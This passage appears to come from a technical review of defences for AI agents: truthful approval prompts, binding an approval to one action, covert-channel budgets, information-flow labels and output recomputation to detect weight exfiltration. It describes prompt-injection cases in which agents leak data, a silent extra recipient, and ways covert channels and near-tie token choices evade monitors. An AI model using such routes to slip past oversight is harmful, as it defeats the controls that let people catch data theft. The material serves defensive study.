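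Bruikman's article announced an open standard meant to end blind signing. An application's developer writes a file that describes what each part of its transactions means, such as which number is the amount and which is the recipient. The wallet combines this file with the values in the transaction and displays the result in ordinary words. The transaction doesn't change, and Ledger, the wallet maker that started the project, says the signing device verifies the added display. If a value is encrypted, the technical specification, Ethereum's *ERC-7730*, lets the wallet decrypt it or show a meaningful substitute.

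The signer now also has to trust the description, which anyone can submit to a shared registry. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation launches Clear Signing standard to end blind signing exploits* explains that independent reviewers can vouch for a description's accuracy, and that each wallet decides which sources to trust.

Readable signing has broad support but isn't yet universal. Ledger began the work in 2023 and transferred it to the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026. Contributors include the wallet makers Trezor and MetaMask and the custody company Fireblocks. Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals* reports that the Foundation hasn't set a date for mandatory adoption. Bruikman gives no figure for the share of transactions that wallets already display in readable form.

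The same approach would suit agent tools with a few fixed fields, such as a tool that sends a payment. It would work less well for shell commands, which can combine thousands of programs in ways nobody could describe in advance.

### Weng's four conditions

Weng adapted the principle to agents in June 2026 under the name Consent Integrity. The design places a mediator, a piece of trusted software, between the agent and the machine. An approval system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions:

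1. The mediator produces the display from the action itself, not from the agent's description.
2. The display includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if the action is encoded.
3. The agent can't draw over the prompt or answer it.
4. Only the action that the person approved can run under that approval.

The coding assistants in Wiz's GhostApproval tests failed the second condition when they showed a harmless file name but left out the sensitive location behind it. An approval prompt in the agent's own chat window that accepts a typed "yes" may fail the third, because a compromised agent might be able to write in the same window.

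No system can fully meet the second condition, because no analyser can explain every program. Weng therefore defines a weaker version that depends on the analyser used. The display must show every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably establish, and must label anything the analyser can't classify as "uninspectable" or "high-risk". The other three conditions stay the same. The target is zero silent bypasses, which are security-relevant actions that run after an approval where the display showed neither the relevant fact nor the label.

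Under this rule, a weaker analyser should produce more warnings rather than more undetected attacks. An attacker also gains less from encoding a command, because the approver sees a warning if the analyser can't decode it. A system that searches only for known dangers would show no warning.

### A harmless script in the prototype

Weng built a prototype in about 500 lines of Python. A harmless request illustrates its main steps. Suppose an agent has written a script, `count_words.py`, that counts the words in a report and prints the total. The agent now asks to run the script, with the command encoded in base64.

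The mediator starts from the intercepted command and ignores the agent's description. It decodes the base64 to get `python3 count_words.py`. This command runs a script, so the mediator must also analyse the script's contents to judge the action. If it observed the agent writing the script, it analysed the contents then and can reuse the result. If the script was already in the project, the mediator opens and analyses it now.

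This script reads one file in the project and prints a number. It doesn't use the network, start other programs, build new code as it runs or write outside the project, so under the design's rules it should run without an approval prompt.

Slightly different circumstances would change the decision. If the agent had downloaded the script, the mediator would show that the command executes code fetched from the network. If the mediator couldn't find the script, or if the command ran a compiled program of unknown origin, it would mark the command uninspectable and ask the person. When the mediator asks, it lists the dangers it found and the number of encoding layers it removed, and shows the original and decoded commands.

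This handles the earlier problem of commands that only name a file, such as `python fetch_joke.py`. But it accepts the results of ordinary build tools without checking everything those tools include, so a harmful library that a build tool downloaded could get through.

### Abuses and ordinary commands

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by other people. The first, GTFOBins, catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or gain higher privileges. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The second, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

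| Prototype's response | Catalogued abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Named a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but about two-thirds of those flags only marked the command as not understood. Ordinary commands received that label even more often, so on these figures it gives an approver no reason to suspect an attack. Flags that named a danger were about three times as common among the abuses as among ordinary commands.

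All 133 silent passes used programs on the prototype's trust list, which run without a prompt unless the prototype detects a danger. The passes varied in seriousness. In 85 cases, the command wrote to a temporary folder or similar location that the prototype treats as harmless, and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would become dangerous only if a later step used them.

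The 10.0% may still be a little optimistic. Weng reduced it from 15.0% by adding checks and then testing on the same catalogue, so the prototype might do worse on abuses outside it. An earlier version had no silent passes on a small set that Weng wrote, even though it let common abuses through.

A shorter trust list leaves fewer programs for an attacker to misuse without a prompt, but it also means more prompts for harmless work. Almost all of the ordinary commands labelled uninspectable got that label only because their program wasn't on the list. Weng argues that an analyser that examines only the requested action can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

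Suppose agents run 10,000 commands, ten of them abuses, and the prototype performs as it did in these tests. It would stop nine of the abuses for a decision but would also prompt the approver about roughly 9,580 harmless commands. Only about one in every 1,065 prompts would be for an abuse, and approval fatigue would probably lead the approver to miss some of them.

Real work should be less extreme, because an agent probably uses a few dozen tools for most of its commands, while the tldr-pages collection covers 6,503, including obscure ones. Adding the agent's usual tools to the trust list would remove many prompts, but it would also give an attacker more trusted programs to misuse. Weng suggests that deeper analysis, such as observing the system calls a program makes, might reduce both problems.

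The tests also cover only part of the design. Weng assumed that the agent can't act without going through the mediator and can't interfere with the prompt, but the prototype enforces neither condition. An agent that found another route to the network could bypass even an accurate display. Weng also used no live agents or human approvers, so the tests didn't measure whether people make better decisions when the display is truthful.

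### Whether people decide better

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did test people. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a note containing hostile instructions, copies the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the file contains raw data that the user did not ask to send.

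The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four displays, and each person made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
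| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last display showed that the attachment came from the raw rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor, with links to the log events that supported this. It didn't label the action as breaking the rules, so the person still had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but each display had only 20 participants. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the 95% interval for this further effect ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. With each of the last two displays, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, which a single sentence may be too short to explain.

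Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they knew nothing about the work beyond what the study showed them. The display also gave them more to read. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 prompts would take about 92 hours, so few companies could use this display for every tool call. The display makes more sense for actions such as sending a file outside the company, where refusing one bad request could justify the time.

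The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software behind the display separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. The study's participants saw only correct statements, so the results don't show what people do when the display states the wrong consequence.

Kodathala and colleagues compared ways of displaying an agent's action for approval, using language models as the approvers. In one test, the user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that trusted software had produced from the actual call, with both addresses in the title.

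Across 23 attacks, the card raised the models' refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of those refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholder text as the body of some messages, and the models objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

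The card puts quotation marks around text values so that the word "true" doesn't look like a yes-or-no setting. It lists every recipient, account and file path that the action affects. It shows names chosen by the agent in a separate section, because a hostile agent could name a field "Verified". It also includes the agent's explanation, labeled as possibly false.

Removing that explanation from the card made almost no difference to the models. But for a simulated approver programmed to believe whatever the agent wrote, removing it cut the success rate of attacks in which the agent lied from 54% to 5%. Nobody has measured whether a busy person behaves more like the models or like this simulated approver. Until someone does, it seems safer to put the agent's description below the real action, or hide it until the approver asks for it, than to print it above the command as Claude Code's prompt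 does.

### Binding an approval to one action

An accurate display protects the approver only if the action stays the same after they approve it. Kodathala and colleagues explain that under European payment rules, the code a customer enters to approve a remote payment becomes invalid if the amount or payee differs from what the customer saw.

An approval system can do the same with a hash, the kind of fixed-length code that DLP software uses to match customer records. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the example of an agent trying to publish a make-up quiz for one student.

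The software records the exact action, including the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times. It adds a hash of the questions so that nobody can change them unnoticed. It then shows this record to the teacher and calculates a hash of the whole record. If the teacher approves, the software saves that hash with the teacher's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a number that it will accept only once.

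Just before publishing the quiz, the software recalculates the hash from the action about to run. If someone has added a second student or changed a question, the hashes won't match, and the software stops and prepares a new request. If they match, it marks the approval as used and publishes the quiz.

Two descriptions of the same action must produce the same hash, so the software first puts them in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and file paths written out in full. Kodathala and colleagues' system also follows symbolic links at this stage if it runs on the machine that holds the files. The hash then covers the file the agent will actually change, which addresses the weakness Wiz found in its tests.

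For `npm test`, the record also needs hashes of the test files and any other files that could change the outcome. Hashing these files is practical for one script but hard for a project with thousands of downloaded files, unless the software runs the tests on a saved copy that nobody can edit.

Circumstances can also change after approval, even if the action stays the same. In the quiz example, the teacher's approval depends on the quiz being unpublished and no student having started it, so the software checks both conditions again before acting. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that also cancels an approval if the relevant state has changed. UT Austin recommends comparing the predicted and observed effects after the action, because the agent's own report isn't evidence that the action went as planned.

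Many developer tools don't bind approvals this strictly. Kodathala and colleagues examined eight approval mechanisms from software for building agents. Three bound the approval to the exact action, and one did so partially. In the other four, something other than the approver's decision could change what ran after the approval. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) reports tests of several agent products in which showing the approver the complete action, then checking that the action about to run matched it exactly, stopped mismatches between the two and still let approved actions run.

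Binding also conflicts with some convenient features. For example, developers can set Claude Code's underlying software to change a command after approval. The change may well make the command safer, but the person who approved it hasn't seen what will run. The developer could avoid this by making the change before the prompt appears.

Permission to skip future prompts is harder to reconcile with exact binding, because it covers actions that don't exist yet. Kodathala and colleagues allow a limited version, in which a person can approve similar actions as long as the recipient, account and file paths stay the same and any amount stays within a maximum. The permission expires and allows only a set number of uses. In their simulations, this stopped a careful but fallible approver from accepting a changed recipient, which had happened 20% of the time without it. But for an approver who sometimes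 accepted requests without reading them, the attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses.

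## Limits that hold when content cannot be read

Sometimes even an accurate prompt can only show that a file's contents are unknown. The file may be encrypted, or its wording may hide a message that no reader could detect. A company can still limit where data comes from, where it goes and how much of it moves, because those limits work whatever form the data takes.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give data to someone else's program and be sure it wouldn't pass the data to the program's owner. The program might save the data in a file for the owner to collect. If the customer prevents that, the program could encode the data in the bill for its work. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, such as varying how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can measure.

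Total isolation would solve the problem, but he considered it impractical because it would forbid even routine requests to the operating system. His next rule lets a confined program call another program only if the other program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The shared package repository in the July 2026 OpenAI incident shows why this rule matters.

For the channels that remain, the customer can dictate what the program puts into them, for instance by calculating the bill independently. Enforcing this can take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how much the channels can carry, which takes fewer resources.

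### How much leakage is acceptable

The US government adopted limits of this kind in the 1980s in its standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The standard's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes covert channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends being able to audit any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. It allows slow channels because the measures that restrict them often slow down legitimate users too.

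A 1993 guide in the same government series, *The Rainbow Books*, found little justification for these particular numbers and recommended basing limits on what the system protects. In one example, a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would leak about 18 images an hour from a collection of 10,000 satellite images. The guide treats this as negligible. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key that is valid for eight hours, the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before all of it leaks.

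The US catalogue of security controls still lists covert channel analysis, but according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes it, not even the one for high-impact systems.

### Counting the choices in each call

For an agent, it is often easier to count calls than seconds. Each call can tell an outside observer only as much as the agent's choice of that call reveals, so:

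leaked bits ≤ number of calls × log₂(distinguishable choices per call)

If an agent makes 500 calls and chooses among 256 options each time, each call carries at most 8 bits. The total is at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. That is a negligible fraction of a large database but enough for fifteen 32-byte keys.

| What could leak | Calls needed at 8 bits each | Sessions of 500 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 32-byte key | 32 | Less than one |
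| 1 MB customer list | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 10 GB database | 10 billion | 20 million |

The bound holds for encrypted and hidden content, but only if the count covers everything the observer can distinguish, including the choice to send nothing. If the observer can also tell apart 60 possible sending times, each call can carry up to 13.9 bits and the session total rises to almost 870 bytes.

Free text makes the bound almost useless, because a single field of 48 base64 characters can hold 288 bits, more than a key. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) therefore proposes passing a model's output through software that allows only a fixed set of results. The size of that set then limits how much can leak, whatever an attacker persuades the model to write.

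*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, applies the same idea by separating private data from public work. Suppose one agent can read a user's calendar and medical appointments, and another can search for flights. The private agent sends a request, the public agent returns 16 flights, and the private agent picks one. The choice reveals at most 4 bits, however much the private agent has read. The request also uses some of the budget, so it has to be short.

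A budget may also work better in tests than its size guarantees. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that limits how much private documents can influence an answer. Without a budget, one version revealed a planted code in 46 of 48 attempts to extract it. With a budget of 16 nats (about 23 bits), it never did. This result is encouraging, but the code had only a million possible values, so 20 bits would have been enough to identify it, and the budget could not guarantee that the code would stay hidden.

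### Labels that follow data

Counting limits the total without considering whether the data is confidential. Information-flow labels record that separately. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft team describes FIDES, which attaches labels to everything an agent reads. A payroll file shows how they work:

1. The tool that opens the file labels its contents with the people who may read them, Ana and Ben.
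2. The agent combines the file with a report that Ben and Chris may read. The result keeps only the readers common to both, so its label is now Ben.
3. The agent compresses the result and encodes it in base64. The output inherits the label of the input, so the unreadable block still carries Ben's name.
4. The agent asks to email the block to an outside accountant. FIDES compares the recipient with the label, finds no match and stops the call.

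The last step does not require decoding the block. Argus, the operating-system monitor described earlier, labels files and processes in a similar way, but FIDES can also label separate pieces of data within one tool result.

A second label records whether data is trusted. Text from an outside email is untrusted, and so is anything the model writes after reading it. FIDES allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it.

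*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool to send data out if either every recipient may read the data or nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. The second condition lets a user ask the agent to send payroll to an accountant whom the data's label doesn't list as a permitted reader. It works against prompt injection but assumes the model itself is honest. A model that an attacker had tampered with could send the file without reading anything untrusted. To stop it, the policy would have to require the first condition.

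FIDES's labels, like Argus's, can spread to harmless work. To limit this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable. The planning model can tell a tool to send the variable's contents without reading them itself. If the planning model needs a fact from the text, a second model with no tools can read it and return a restricted answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain hidden instructions.

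CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, determines more of the work in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and CaMeL checks this record before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states that untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes but can't add a new one, and argues that this guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together.

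### What labels prevent, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With no defence, 152 prompt injections succeeded. With label checks, none did, excluding cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. However, the researchers had marked every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

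The checks also stopped many tasks when there was no attack. These results are for GPT-4o:

| Tasks | No checks | Checks on an ordinary agent | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Better models narrow the gap, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But FIDES fails some tasks by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works.

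Kolluri and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair to labels, because an agent without them would normally ask a person before every consequential action. They counted the approvals that each design would need in the tasks it completed, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
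| Approval only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which plans around the labels | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the team's own design, can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This avoids many prompts but makes the one decision more important. If the email also contains instructions in invisible text, the person vouches for those without seeing them.

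CaMeL has a similar drawback. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that let a program reveal confidential facts without the labels showing it. Their own system has machine-checked proofs that its labels follow every information flow the proofs cover. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

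By design, FIDES tracks the data inside a call but not what an observer could infer from the agent's decision to make that call. Preventing this inference would mean banning almost every outside action once the agent had read anything confidential. Limiting the number of calls is a more practical way to reduce this leak.

### Approved destinations and isolation

A list of approved destinations also works on unreadable data, but it has to be specific. *CONTINUITY* (2026) warns that a permission may authorise an agent without specifying the exact destination. For example, if a company approves a whole file-sharing site, it approves every account on it, including an attacker's, so approving one account or folder is safer.

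Specific lists of allowed destinations take more work to maintain and block legitimate actions more often. An agent booking travel may need to write to a hotel that nobody has listed, and a research agent may need access to hundreds of websites. Each new destination causes either a delay or another approval prompt.

The list also doesn't limit what an approved destination receives, as Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. His company's monitor gives each destination a budget for suspicious content that refills over time. Once the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. But the monitor's own scanner estimates how much to deduct for each message, so it may deduct too little when a message is hidden in ordinary wording. Counting every choice that could carry hidden content would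 avoid this problem, but harmless emails would then use up the budget within minutes.

Caps on total volume don't need such an estimate. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. However, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that strict caps can harm legitimate users. *SNAS* (2026), a design for isolated workloads at the data company Snowflake, limits bandwidth, requests and connections. These limits make it slow to steal a database, but they do little to protect a password or key, as with limits on a session.

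Isolation gives stronger protection because an agent with no route to the network can't send anything over it, encoded or not. But the agent also can't install a library, look up documentation or deliver its work. The company can copy approved packages into the isolated environment beforehand, but someone then has to keep the copies up to date. The finished work also has to leave the environment eventually, along with anything hidden in it.

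### Refusing what nobody can read

The safe default for an opaque action is to refuse it or ask a person. Applying this default to every command would overwhelm the approver with prompts, since Weng's prototype labelled 87% of ordinary commands uninspectable.

Isolation makes the rule more practical. Software can let an unreadable program run without a prompt if the program has no network access, no confidential files and only a disposable copy of the project. The approver then decides only when a program needs more access. If 8,700 of 10,000 actions are unreadable and one in 50 of those needs more access, the approver gets 174 prompts instead of 8,700. The one-in-50 figure is an assumption, and the reduction would be smaller for an agent that mostly works with outside services.

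Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends similar tiers. Read-only actions run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. Fixed rules determine the final tier, because hostile text could lead a language model to misclassify an action as low-risk.

If no reviewer answers in time, AWS's usual fallback is to block the action. An overnight job that needs to upload an encrypted backup might therefore wait until morning. A company can avoid this by approving that backup program and destination in advance, but AWS warns against permissions that cover every future action of a given type.

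The default also has to hold when part of the system breaks. Metere's monitor blocks a message if an active check crashes. But if the model that rewrites messages is unavailable, the monitor sends them without rewriting. Email still gets delivered, but a company that relies on rewriting is without that protection during the outage.

### Recomputing a model's output

Some hidden messages depend on tampering with how a model chooses its words. A model normally calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random. An attacker who controls the server can instead choose tokens that encode a message, as in Hopper and colleagues' method. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that removes most of the attacker's freedom to choose tokens. The researchers designed it to stop a compromised server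 from leaking the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The server records the seed, a number that determines all the random choices. A separate trusted machine then takes a random sample of replies and uses the same model and seed to recompute which token the server should have chosen at each position. Honest servers don't always match exactly, because small rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, deals with distinguishing this noise from a real change. The verifier accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain, which gives a bound like the one for tool calls:

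hidden bits ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(acceptable tokens)

A position with only one acceptable token can't hide any information, while a position with two can hide one bit. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, a 500-token reply could hide about 10 bits.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount of information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

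These results assume that the verifier and its logs are secure, that the attacker can't predict which replies it will check, and that the server can't send signals in other ways, such as timing. The check also requires the model's weights, so the developer can usually run it, but a company that rents access to the model can't.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine weak evidence from many replies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, do this with a running score that starts at 1. After each reply, they multiply it by:

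1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch above a certain size and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly each reply affects the score. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. For an honest server, each reply multiplies a score by at most 1 on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q raises that limit to 1%. This holds only if the prompts and the serving software stay like those used for the estimate.

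The monitor raised no false alarms in tests on four models. It caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seed could hide their changes among the near-ties. At the highest rate tested, the monitor caught all of these attackers on two models, 1.7% on the third and none on the fourth. On the fourth model, the attacker could send 0.03 bits per token, so a 32-byte key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 replies of the length used in the test.

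An approver can use the check only to detect tampering with the server. If an agent obeys a malicious web page, recomputing its output gives the same result, because the model did write that output. The same is true if an attacker trained the hidden code into the model.

### What people still have to decide

All these limits depend on decisions that software can't make alone, such as who may read the payroll file, which accountant may receive it, and whether that permission should last beyond this month. The label can show that the accountant isn't an authorised reader, but not whether the company has just hired her. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let Prudentia request blanket permission to release private data, because the right answer depends so much on the situation. A person approves each release instead.

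The right byte limit depends on how valuable the secret is and for how long. A limit of 500 bytes per session may be reasonable for an agent that works with a large customer database. A key is better kept away from the agent, with trusted software using it on the agent's behalf. If the agent must hold a key, a short expiry time reduces the harm from a leak.

These decisions are best made before the work starts, by someone who knows the data and isn't in the middle of another task. The approver can then handle the exceptions. Suppose an agent asks to send an encrypted 3 MB archive to an accountant. The prompt could show that the archive contains payroll data, that the finance department has approved the accountant's address for payroll, and that previous months' files were about 40 KB. The approver can't read the archive, but has a good reason to ask why it is so large.
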